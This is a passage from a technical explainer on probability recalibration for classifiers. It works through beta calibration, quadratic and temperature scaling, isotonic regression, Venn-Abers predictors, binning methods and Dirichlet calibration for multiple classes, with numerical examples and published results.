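The curve also has the wrong shape for overconfident scores. It is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the ends, whereas the curve for T = 2 is flattest in the middle and steepest at the ends. The conference paper *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) explains that the logistic curve assumes scores are too close to the middle and pushes them outwards. The original form of the boosting method AdaBoost tends to produce scores that are too close to 0 or 1. On a satellite dataset, applying Platt scaling to AdaBoost's probabilities worsened both its log loss and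 its Brier score.

### Beta calibration

The normal distribution is a natural model for logits, which can take any value, but not for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Kull and colleagues therefore start from the beta distribution, whose density on this range is proportional to

p^(u − 1) × (1 − p)^(w − 1).

The positive numbers u and w determine the shape. Suppose the scores of positive cases have the parameters u₁ and w₁, and those of negative cases u₀ and w₀. Dividing one density by the other gives, up to a constant factor,

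p^a / (1 − p)^b, with a = u₁ − u₀ and b = w₀ − w₁.

Taking the logarithm and adding the log ratio of the class shares gives the beta calibration formula, a log p − b log(1 − p) + c.

Suppose the scores of the positives have density 3p², those of the negatives have density 2(1 − p), and the classes are equally common. The odds of a positive are then 3p²/(2(1 − p)), so a = 2, b = 1 and c = log 1.5. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.43, and a score of 0.9 to 0.92.

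Beta calibration can be exactly right even if neither class's scores follow a beta distribution, because only the ratio of the two densities matters. Kull and colleagues found random forests whose scores for negative examples did not follow a beta distribution closely, yet the fitted calibration curve still looked reasonable.

The slope a controls the curve near 0, where log(1 − p) is almost constant, and the slope b controls it near 1, where log p is almost constant. Beta calibration can therefore lower high scores while leaving low ones nearly unchanged. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, it returns the original scores.

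Any logistic regression program can fit the curve, with log p and −log(1 − p) as inputs. The fit may give a negative a or b, which makes the curve fall over part of the range. Kull and colleagues suggest setting such a coefficient to zero and refitting the others, though this never happened in their main experiments. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) avoids negative values by writing each coefficient as an exponential and optimising the exponent.

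Kull and colleagues also use beta calibration to test whether a classifier is calibrated, by measuring the area between the fitted curve and the diagonal. A large area is evidence of miscalibration, but a small area is less informative because the true curve may have a shape that beta calibration cannot fit.

### Quadratic scaling

In the normal model for Platt scaling, both classes have the same variance. *Structured Matrix Scaling* drops this condition. If the logits have mean m₁ and variance v₁ for positive cases and m₀ and v₀ for negative ones, Bayes' rule gives log odds of

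(1/(2v₀) − 1/(2v₁))z² + (m₁/v₁ − m₀/v₀)z + c,

where c depends on the means, variances and class shares but not on z. If the variances are equal, the squared term vanishes and the formula reduces to Platt scaling on logits. Normal logits are a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, and in practice the three coefficients come from a logistic regression on z and z².

A quadratic curve always has a turning point. Suppose the classes are equally common, with mean 2 and variance 4 for positives, and mean −2 and variance 8 for negatives. The log odds are then −0.0625z² + 0.75z + 0.10. They peak at z = 6, which is a score of 0.9975, where the true frequency of positives is 0.91. Above that score, positives become less likely as the score rises, because the negatives have a wider distribution and therefore a thicker tail.

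If this fall is real, the fitted curve should include it. *Structured Matrix Scaling* proves that the corrected scores are calibrated even when the curve maps two different scores to the same value. But if the calibration set contains few cases beyond the turning point, the fall in the fitted curve may be an artefact of the formula.

### What each recalibrator can correct

Suppose a classifier is overconfident only at high scores. It gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.75. The table shows the corrected scores after fitting each recalibrator with unlimited data. The last two columns apply the fitted curves to scores that were not in the calibration set.

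| Recalibrator | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.175 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.135 | 0.43 | 0.785 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Beta calibration | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Temperature scaling treats 0.1 and 0.9 symmetrically, so their corrected values must add up to 1, but the true frequencies add up to 0.85. The best temperature halves the error at 0.9 and creates an error at 0.1 equal to the half that remains. The L1 error therefore stays at 0.05, although the log loss improves.

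Platt scaling could match the frequencies at scores 0.1 and 0.9 exactly, but it would then map 0.5 to 0.37. When fitted to all three scores, it spreads the error among them, and its L1 error is 0.047. Beta calibration and quadratic scaling both match all three frequencies, but their outputs differ widely at a score of 0.999, and we cannot tell from the calibration data which is right.

Temperature scaling also fails when some scores are overconfident and others underconfident, because it moves all of them towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. The *CalArena* model is overconfident when it predicts 0.6, where the true frequency is 0.5, and underconfident when it predicts 0.9, where the true frequency is 0.99. Platt scaling on logits corrects both scores with a = 2.56 and c = −1.04.

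None of these recalibrators can follow a curve that crosses the diagonal many times. When the correction must be complicated, Silva Filho and colleagues suggest a non-parametric recalibrator, which does not assume a fixed formula. But quadratic scaling and beta calibration were among the best methods on tabular data in *CalArena*, so simple curves often suffice.

### Ensemble temperature scaling

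Ensemble temperature scaling averages the temperature-scaled score, the original score and 0.5:

w₁σ(z/T) + w₂p + w₃/2.

The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are fitted together with T by minimising the log loss. With T = 2 and weights of 0.6 on the temperature-scaled score, 0.3 on the original score and 0.1 on the constant 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. With k classes, the constant is 1/k.

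The constant part keeps corrected scores away from 0 and 1. In this example they stay between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the loss from confident mistakes. But the method still maps 0.5 to itself and 0.1 and 0.9 to values symmetric around 0.5, so it cannot correct errors that affect only one end of the scale.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

The logit of a score of 0 or 1 is infinite, so software has to replace it with a finite number. The package that accompanies *Structured Matrix Scaling* limits logits to about ±90.

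Even a single such score can distort the fit. Suppose 1,000 cases have a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are positive. These scores are calibrated, so the best temperature is 1. Adding one negative case with a logit of 90, and so a score of practically 1, contributes a loss of about 90/T. This raises the best temperature to 1.22, which changes every 0.9 to 0.86 but leaves the wrong score at practically 1.

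Rounding alone can produce these scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability whose logit is above about 17 is stored as exactly 1. When the recalibrator recomputes the logit from the stored probability, the logit jumps from 17 to 90. The equivalence between logits and probabilities that Mattei and Loureiro prove therefore holds only up to rounding. Saving the network's original logits avoids the problem.

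### Temperatures of zero and infinity

If the classifier is right on every calibration case, making the scores more extreme always lowers the log loss. The best T is then zero, and every corrected score is 0 or 1. *Structured Matrix Scaling* calls this an infinite temperature, but 1/T becomes infinite, not T.

A calibration set is most likely to contain no misclassified cases when it is small. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of classifying all the cases in a set of 20 correctly. If recalibration then makes all its scores 0 or 1, the first mistake on new data has an infinite log loss. Mattei and Loureiro prove that one misclassified calibration case is enough to give the loss a unique minimum.

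One remedy is to require T to be at least 1. The corrected scores are then never more confident than the originals, but temperature scaling can't correct underconfidence, which Hekler and colleagues found in recent image models. Another remedy is Laplace smoothing, which Berta and colleagues use to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1. In the two-class experiments of *Structured Matrix Scaling*, temperature scaling reduced the average log loss by 0.0167 with smoothing and by 0.0142 without it.

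The fitted temperature can also be infinite. Suppose 30 cases with a score of 0.9 are all positive, and one case with a logit of 90, whose score rounds to 1, is negative. The logits of the positive cases sum to about 66, which is less than 90, so the log loss is lowest at 1/T = 0, where every score becomes 0.5.

Platt scaling, beta calibration and quadratic scaling have a similar problem. Their fitted coefficients grow without limit if some threshold on the score, not necessarily 0.5, separates the positive calibration cases from the negative ones. Platt's original method prevents this by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

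### A convergence fault in temperature scaling code

*Structured Matrix Scaling* reports that the widely used original code by Guo and colleagues sometimes stopped before reaching the best temperature, although the problem is easy to solve. On two-class tabular tasks, the code increased the average log loss by 0.0043, while a correct fit reduced it by 0.0142. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the code.

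Other developers had built on this code. The temperature scaling module in Lightning UQ Box, for example, adapts it. Published comparisons that used the faulty version may therefore underestimate how well temperature scaling works. *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn* recounts how a contributor added scikit-learn's own implementation in 2025. That implementation uses a standard method for minimising functions of one variable.

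Comparing the log loss on the calibration set before and after temperature scaling can reveal a failed fit. Since T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged, the best temperature cannot give a higher loss than the original scores. If the loss is higher at the fitted temperature, the optimiser has not found the minimum.

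## Isotonic regression and binning as recalibrators

A recalibrator that assumes no formula for the calibration curve can fit almost any shape, but it needs more data than one that does. Most such methods average the labels of calibration cases with similar scores, and they differ mainly in how they group the cases.

| Score | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
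| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the observed fraction of positives in that bin. With two equal-mass bins, the three lower scores in the table become 1/3 and the three higher scores become 2/3. With equal-width bins, some bins may contain few calibration cases or none. The implementation by Berta and colleagues gives an empty bin the overall fraction of positives.

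The main drawback is that different scores, such as 0.60 and 0.90 here, become equal, which raises the refinement error if their true frequencies differ.

Suppose a classifier is already calibrated and its scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. With B bins, the true frequencies in each bin cover a range of width 1/B. Their variance is 1/(12B²), which is the increase in the refinement error of the Brier score. Chance in the observed frequencies adds a squared calibration error of about B/(6n) for n calibration cases. The total increase is

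1/(12B²) + B/(6n),

which is smallest when B is the cube root of n. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, the Brier score rises by 0.0008 + 0.0017 = 0.0025, and the L1 error rises from zero to about 0.031.

Gupta and colleagues prove that, for every population, the calibration error of histogram binning is at most of order √(B/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, if a few separate cases determine the equal-mass bins. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove guarantees for the original method, which uses all the cases both to place the boundaries and to compute the frequencies. On a credit default dataset, they found that splitting the cases made the results significantly worse in practice.

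### Isotonic regression

In 2002 Zadrozny and Elkan proposed a method that chooses the bins from the labels. It requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower probability. With the cases sorted by score, isotonic regression finds the values g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ that minimise

(Y₁ − g₁)² + … + (Yₙ − gₙ)².

The same values also minimise the log loss on the calibration set, which is how Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, define them.

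The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds these values exactly. It starts with each label as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the mean of its labels.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Start with the labels | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Merge the second and third cases | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Add the fourth case to that block | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1 |

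The values no longer decrease as the score rises, so the algorithm stops. A new case takes the value of a nearby block, such as the block containing the calibration case with the closest score.

The fitted values are also the slopes of the highest convex curve that never rises above the running total of positives, plotted against the number of cases. Here the running totals, starting from zero cases, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The curve passes through the totals after zero, one, four and six cases, and its slopes are 0, 1/3 and 1.

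Isotonic regression gives every score in a block the frequency of positives in that block. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) describes it as a form of histogram binning that learns its bins from the data. The recalibrated scores are therefore perfectly calibrated on the calibration set, but this is not evidence that they are calibrated on new cases.

If the true calibration curve decreases over some range of scores, isotonic regression cannot fit the decrease and merges the cases there into blocks that each share one score. With unlimited data the merged scores are still calibrated, since each block's score equals the average outcome in that block, but merging raises the refinement error.

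### Outputs of 0 and 1

In the example, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to a new case with a score of 0.95, based on two positives. If that case is negative, its log loss is infinite. This can also happen with large samples, because the top block has the value 1 whenever the highest-scoring calibration case is positive, and the bottom block has the value 0 whenever the lowest-scoring one is negative.

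With n calibration cases, the chance that a new case has an infinite loss is at most 2/(n + 1). A negative case can get a probability of 1 only if it scores higher than every negative calibration case. If all n + 1 cases come from the same population, at most one is the highest-scoring negative and each is equally likely to be that one, so the chance that it is the new case is at most 1/(n + 1). The same limit applies to positives that get a probability of 0. With 1,000 calibration cases, the combined limit is about one new case in 500, but a single such case makes the average loss over the whole test set infinite.

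*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) tested six classifiers on the Adult dataset of census records, with 1,000 calibration cases and more than 43,000 test cases. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six.

Clipping the probabilities is a common remedy, but the choice of limit is arbitrary and can dominate the result. A wrong prediction clipped to the limit has a log loss of 6.9 if the limit is 0.001 and 34.5 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested adding two artificial cases instead, a positive one with a score below all the others and a negative one with a score above them. In the six-case example, this changes the fitted values to 2/5 for the four lower scores and 2/3 for the two upper ones.

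### How far isotonic regression can overfit

With more blocks, there are fewer cases per block, so chance has more influence on each fitted value. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of different fitted values for n cases is at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3). With 1,000 cases, the limit is about 88.

The proof uses the fact that the labels are 0 or 1. A block with the value 3/4 must contain at least four cases, and one with the value 2/5 at least five. Few fractions have small denominators, so a fit with many different values needs large blocks. With 18 cases, a fit can have at most seven different values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

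Rossellini and colleagues use this limit to derive the first bound on the L1 error of isotonic regression on new cases that requires no assumptions about the calibration curve. The bound is of order √(log n)/n^(1/6), which, apart from the logarithm, matches the histogram binning rate √(B/n) with B = n^(2/3) bins. A hundred times as much data only about halves the bound.

The typical error is probably much smaller, because n^(2/3) blocks is the worst case. Earlier work that assumed normally distributed noise found about n^(1/3) blocks on average, which makes √(B/n) about 1/n^(1/3).

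### Centred isotonic regression

Isotonic regression gives all scores in a block the same value, then jumps to a new value at the next block. Oron and Flournoy proposed a smoother version for dose-response studies in *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017). It assigns each block's value only to the block's mean score and draws straight lines between these points.

In the example, the block centres are at scores of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.825, with values of 0, 1/3 and 1. A score of 0.60 lies 40% of the way from the second centre to the third, so its corrected value is 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.60. A score of 0.30 becomes 0.17. Cases that isotonic regression would merge therefore keep their order.

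Centred isotonic regression is flat beyond the first and last centres, so it can still map scores there to exactly 0 or 1. In the two-class tabular experiments of Berta and colleagues, it raised the average log loss about as much as ordinary isotonic regression did.

### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors deal with the uncertainty about a new case's label by trying both possibilities. The second half of the name comes from the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who published the pooling algorithm in 1955. In the version that Vovk and colleagues developed for use with a separate calibration set, the procedure for each new case is as follows:

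1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression, and call the new case's fitted value p₀.
2. Change its label to 1, fit again, and call the fitted value p₁.
3. If a single probability is necessary, use p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose a new case has a score of 0.95. If we give it the label 0, the labels sorted by score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and isotonic regression merges the last three into a block with the value 2/3. If we give it the label 1, the last three all have the value 1. The pair for the new case is therefore (2/3, 1), and the merged probability is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75.

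Vovk and colleagues show how to avoid refitting for each case by computing both values in advance for every possible position of the new score. Each prediction then takes only a quick search through a sorted list.

**The guarantee.** Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population. Let P be p₁ if the new case is positive and p₀ if it is negative. Then P is perfectly calibrated:

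E[Y | P] = P.

This holds for any number of calibration cases and any classifier trained on other data, because when the added label is the true one, the new case is one of n + 1 cases in an ordinary isotonic fit and is equally likely to be any of them. Exactly 70% of the cases with a fitted value of 0.7 are positive, so if the new case has that fitted value, it is positive with probability 0.7.

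The guarantee is limited because one cannot tell which of the two numbers is P without knowing the label. It holds even with no calibration cases, when the pair is always (0, 1), because P is then the label itself. A useful prediction also requires p₀ and p₁ to be close together.

The guarantee does not cover the merged probability, whose L1 error need not be zero. The merged probability always lies between p₀ and p₁, so it is close to the calibrated number when the two are close. The guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a single fixed calibration set, *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves calibration only in the limit of large samples.

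The width of the range from p₀ to p₁ reflects only how much one more case can change the fit, so the pair is not a confidence interval for the true frequency. For example, if a new score falls in a block of 100 cases, half of them positive, and the blocks do not change, p₀ and p₁ differ by about 0.01, while the standard error of the block's frequency is 0.05. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) nonetheless treats the width as a measure of uncertainty.

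Vovk and Petej merge p₀ and p₁ into the single probability p that minimises the worst-case extra log loss compared with using P. The extra loss is log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) for a negative case and log(p₁/p) for a positive one. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

The merged probability is never 0 or 1. If the calibration set has k₋ negatives and k₊ positives, the merged probability lies between 1/(k₋ + 2) and 1 − 1/(k₊ + 2). With 500 of each, the range is 0.002 to 0.998, and the log loss on any one example is at most about 6.2.

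A simplified version fits the isotonic regressions to the same cases that trained the classifier, and it can lose the guarantee. Vovk and Petej give the example of a classifier that scores every new case higher than any training case. The pair is then about (2/3, 1) for every new case, although only half of all cases are positive.

The cross-Venn-Abers predictor is a safer way to use all the data. It divides the data into folds, uses each fold in turn as the calibration set for a classifier trained on the others, and combines the resulting pairs of probabilities with geometric means. Vovk and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for it, but in their experiments it usually had the lowest loss.

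### Smoothing splines

A cubic spline is a smooth curve made of pieces of cubic polynomials. Spline calibration, which Lucena proposed in 2018, fits such a curve S to the scores and labels by minimising

loss on the calibration set + λ ∫ S″(x)² dx.

The integral measures how sharply the curve bends. A large λ forces the curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the individual labels. One can choose λ by cross-validation. The curve has no steps, so it rarely gives two different scores the same value. But the formula allows the curve to fall, so it can reverse the order of some cases.

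A second spline method fits a smooth curve to the running total of positives, which is also used to describe isotonic regression, and takes the slope of the curve as the corrected probability. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, the positives among the lowest-scoring share t of cases make up t²/2 of all cases, and the slope of this curve is t, the correct probability. The advantage, Berta and colleagues explain, is that the totals are much less noisy than the labels.

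### Bayesian binning

Bayesian binning into quantiles, the recalibrator of Naeini and colleagues, averages the outputs of equal-mass histograms with many different bin counts instead of choosing one count. It gives more weight to histograms that make the observed labels more probable. In the six-case example, with every frequency equally likely in advance, the weights for one, two and three bins are 22%, 21% and 57%. The three histograms turn a score of 0.90 into 0.50, 0.67 and 1, and the weighted average is 0.82. The averaged curve still has steps, but they are smaller and more numerous than a typical single histogram's.

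### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues designed scaling-binning to need little data, like Platt scaling, but with a calibration error that one can measure. It fits a smooth function such as Platt's to one part of the calibration set, uses a second part to divide the function's outputs into equal-mass bins, and uses a third to compute the mean output in each bin. It then replaces each output with its bin's mean. Histogram binning uses the mean label instead. In a bin near 0.5 with ten cases, the mean label has a standard error of 0.16. The function's outputs in a narrow bin are nearly equal, so their mean is much more precise.

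The guarantee is that, with high probability, the squared L2 calibration error is at most twice that of the best function in the chosen family, plus ε². This requires a family that meets some technical conditions and a number of cases proportional to B + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with B/ε² for histogram binning. If no function in the family fits well, the error can still be large, but a test set can reveal it because the recalibrated classifier has only B different outputs. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 cases and 100 bins per class, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning.

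### Few and many calibration cases

Suppose the six scores in the example were already calibrated and equally common in the population. Any recalibration would then make them worse, and the table shows how much worse each method makes them after it is fitted to the six labels.

| Recalibrator | Corrected scores | L1 error | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, two bins | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
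| Isotonic regression | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1 | 0.142 | 0.030 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.60, 0.87, 1 | 0.103 | 0.013 |
| Venn-Abers, merged | 0.29, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.017 |

Isotonic regression does worst here because it can form blocks of one or two cases and use each block's observed frequency as the probability, without adjustment. This problem is general, though the exact numbers depend on the labels. Histogram binning has the lowest L1 error but not the lowest Brier score, because it merges scores with very different true frequencies. Venn-Abers moves the extreme values towards the middle.

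The advantage of Venn-Abers over isotonic regression is clearest on small samples. Vovk and colleagues report that on nine very small datasets, a simplified version of Venn-Abers had the lower Brier score in 52 of 54 comparisons. With 1,000 calibration cases from the Adult data, the difference was small. For logistic regression, the Brier score was 0.109 with Venn-Abers and 0.110 with isotonic regression. With the full Adult training set, the two methods scored almost the same. Log loss can remain a problem for isotonic regression even on large samples, because the method can give probabilities of 0 and 1 at any sample size. In tests by Manokhin and Grønhaug, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score on average but slightly raised the log loss.

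The worse the logistic curve fits, the fewer cases these methods need to beat a logistic recalibrator. With evenly spread scores, as before, and 1,000 cases, sampling error in the two parameters of Platt scaling on logits adds only about 0.0003 to the Brier score if the curve has the right shape. Histogram binning with ten bins adds 0.0025. Isotonic regression adds about 0.002, by a standard large-sample approximation, and doesn't require choosing the number of bins. But if the best logistic curve is typically off by 0.03, this misfit adds 0.0009 however much data there is. Histogram binning with the best number of bins then overtakes Platt scaling at roughly 4,000 cases, and isotonic regression does so somewhat earlier.

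*In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification* (Aavola, 2025) found the same trade-off in simulations with five known calibration curves and 100 runs per curve. Platt scaling and beta calibration were stable but had large systematic errors where the true curve did not match their formulas. Isotonic regression and simplified Venn-Abers had lower average errors, with slightly more variation between runs where the curve was complicated. Histogram binning produced visible errors at its fixed bin boundaries.

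## Recalibrating more than two classes

A recalibrator corrects a single number when there are two classes, but it has to correct a vector of k probabilities when there are k classes. The right correction for one class may then depend on the scores of the others. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds and outputs only three different score vectors, each equally often.

| Scores for cat, dog, bird | True frequencies |
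|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 28%, 64%, 8% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 10%, 10%, 80% |

Only the second vector is wrong, because the classifier mistakes some cats for dogs. Its gaps add up to 0.36, so the L1 error is 0.12.

### One-versus-rest recalibration

One-versus-rest recalibration makes any two-class recalibrator usable with more classes:

1. For each class, relabel the calibration cases as 1 if they belong to it and 0 otherwise.
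2. Fit a two-class recalibrator, such as isotonic regression, to these labels and the scores for that class.
3. For a new case, apply all k recalibrators and divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

With unlimited data, each recalibrator in the example learns the true frequency of its class at each score for that class.

| Original scores | Before dividing | Sum | After dividing |
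|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.81, 0.10, 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.19, 0.64, 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.21, 0.70, 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.19, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.17, 0.09, 0.73 |

The second and third vectors have the same cat score, 0.1, so both get 0.19, the average of 28% and 10%. The scores are calibrated class by class before the division but not after it. Photographs with a new dog score of 0.70 show dogs 64% of the time, and those with a new bird score of 0.73 show birds 80% of the time. The division raises the L1 error from 0.067 to 0.105. It also makes the third vector's bird score wrong, although the original score of 0.8 was correct.

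Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, explain that one-versus-rest recalibration assumes the frequency of a class depends only on its own score. They also note that two earlier studies of histogram binning reported their best results without dividing the recalibrated scores by their sum, although the resulting outputs are not valid probability vectors.

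One-versus-rest recalibration also cannot correct errors that cancel within each class. In the six-vector example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, class-wise calibration already holds, so each class's recalibrator would leave its scores unchanged and all six vectors would remain miscalibrated.

Another difficulty is that each class may have few positive cases. Guo and colleagues used 25,000 calibration images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, or about 25 per class. On five of the seven text and image datasets that Arad and Rosset tested, one-versus-rest isotonic regression had a worse average rank by log loss than no recalibration. Berta and colleagues found that methods designed for whole vectors gain the advantage as the number of classes grows.

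### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature, vector and matrix scaling. All three change the logits z₁, …, zₖ and then apply the softmax, so the outputs add up to 1 without a separate correction.

| Recalibrator | New logit for class j | Parameters | k = 3 | k = 26 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zⱼ/T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | vⱼzⱼ + bⱼ | 2k | 6 | 52 | 2,000 |
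| Matrix scaling | wⱼ₁z₁ + … + wⱼₖzₖ + bⱼ | k(k + 1) | 12 | 702 | 1,001,000 |

Some of these parameters are redundant. Adding the same number to every intercept, or to every weight in one column of the matrix, shifts all the new logits by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. Matrix scaling therefore has k² − 1 effective parameters, or 8 for three classes.

In the example, the best temperature is 1.17, which turns every 0.8 into 0.747 and every 0.1 into 0.127. The classifier's accuracy is also 74.7%, so top-class calibration now holds exactly. But the L1 error rises from 0.12 to 0.173, because temperature scaling changes the two vectors that were already correct and still gives cats and birds equal scores in the second vector.

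Something similar can happen with real networks. Kull, Perello-Nieto and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, applied temperature scaling to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The binned estimate for the top class fell from 0.045 to 0.008, but the scores for one of the ten classes were still off in the same direction in every bin.

Vector scaling cannot fully correct the example either. It must treat cats and birds identically to leave the first and third vectors unchanged, but their frequencies for the second vector are 28% and 8%. Matrix scaling can correct all three vectors, because the new logit for cats may depend on the score for dogs.

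The drawback of matrix scaling is overfitting. By a standard large-sample approximation, each freely fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the log loss on new cases, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 26 classes and 1,000 calibration cases, the added loss is about 0.0005 for temperature scaling, 0.026 for vector scaling and 0.34 for matrix scaling.

Guo and colleagues saw this effect on a 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling reduced the binned estimate from 4.6% to 1.0%. On CIFAR-100, where it had 10,100 parameters and 5,000 calibration images, it raised the estimate from 16.5% to 25.5%. On ImageNet the fit did not converge. They concluded that a recalibrator with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set even with regularisation (a penalty on large parameter values, added to the loss).

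### Dirichlet calibration

Kull and colleagues reached almost the same formula as matrix scaling by extending beta calibration to more classes. The Dirichlet distribution is the counterpart of the beta distribution for probability vectors. Its density at (p₁, …, pₖ) is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ − 1),

where the α's are positive numbers. Suppose that the score vectors of the cases in class j follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αⱼ₁, …, αⱼₖ, and that πⱼ is the share of cases in that class. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of class j given the score vector is proportional to

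(πⱼ/Bⱼ) × p₁^(αⱼ₁ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αⱼₖ − 1),

where Bⱼ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The logarithm of this expression is

bⱼ + wⱼ₁ log p₁ + … + wⱼₖ log pₖ,

with wⱼₗ = αⱼₗ − 1 and bⱼ = log πⱼ − log Bⱼ. The corrected vector is therefore the softmax of a linear function of the log probabilities.

For instance, if the classes are equally common and each class has α = 3 for its own entry and 1 for the others, the true probabilities are proportional to the squares of the scores, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/2. With two classes, the formula has 2² − 1 = 3 effective parameters and is the same as beta calibration. Like beta calibration, the formula can be right even if the scores do not follow the distributions used to derive it.

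The following weights correct the cat, dog and bird classifier.

| New logit for | log p(cat) | log p(dog) | log p(bird) | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The off-diagonal weight of 0.60 and the intercept multiply the cat score by (10 × dog score)^0.60. If the dog score is 0.1, this factor is 1 and the vector stays the same. If the dog score is 0.8, the factor is 3.5, so the second vector becomes (0.35, 0.8, 0.1). Dividing by the sum, 1.25, gives (0.28, 0.64, 0.08), which matches the true frequencies.

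The same weight also affects vectors outside the calibration set. It turns (0.49, 0.01, 0.50) into about (0.19, 0.02, 0.79), because a dog score of 0.01 cuts the cat score to a quarter. Nothing in the three original vectors supports this change.

Kull and colleagues describe a fitted off-diagonal weight of this kind for a network that reads house numbers. The weight raised the probability of the digit 2 when the score for 8 was high, and 26 fewer 2s were misread as 8s.

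Dirichlet calibration differs from matrix scaling mainly in that it starts from log probabilities, so it works with any classifier. A network's original logits contain slightly more information, because the softmax discards their overall level. In 14 comparisons on image networks, using the logits gave a lower log loss 11 times, but the average difference was below 1%.

### Penalties on off-diagonal weights and intercepts

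To limit overfitting, Kull and colleagues minimise

mean log loss + λ × mean squared off-diagonal weight + μ × mean squared intercept.

The diagonal weights have no penalty, so each class can have its own temperature. A large λ suppresses interactions between classes, and a large μ keeps the intercepts small. In the example, the correction lowers the log loss by 0.043. With λ = μ = 0.001, the penalty on the correction is only 0.0007, so the fit would keep nearly all of the correction. With λ = μ = 1, the penalty would be 0.70, and the fit would keep very little of it. Kull and colleagues choose both values by cross-validation on the calibration set.

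They also tested whether the off-diagonal weights that remain under the penalty are useful. They applied the same penalties to matrix scaling on 14 image networks and then set the fitted off-diagonal weights to zero. For six networks the log loss barely changed, because the penalty had already removed these weights. For the other eight it rose significantly, so those weights had captured real confusions between classes.

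The original tabular experiment combined 21 public datasets with 11 classifiers, including naive Bayes, random forests and support vector machines. The datasets, listed in the paper's supplement, have 3 to 15 classes, and most have fewer than 5,000 cases. For each of 25 train-test splits, Kull and colleagues divided the training data into three folds, fitted a recalibrator to the predictions for each held-out fold, and averaged the outputs of the three recalibrators. The table gives average ranks by log loss (1 is best) over 229 of the 231 combinations, because the other two took too long to run.

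| Recalibrator | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration, ordinary squared (L2) penalty | 2.73 |
| Dirichlet calibration, off-diagonal and intercept penalties | 3.48 |
| Beta calibration, one-versus-rest | 4.21 |
| Vector scaling | 4.38 |
| Equal-width binning, one-versus-rest | 5.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.66 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 5.93 |
| Equal-mass binning, one-versus-rest | 6.28 |
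| None | 7.24 |

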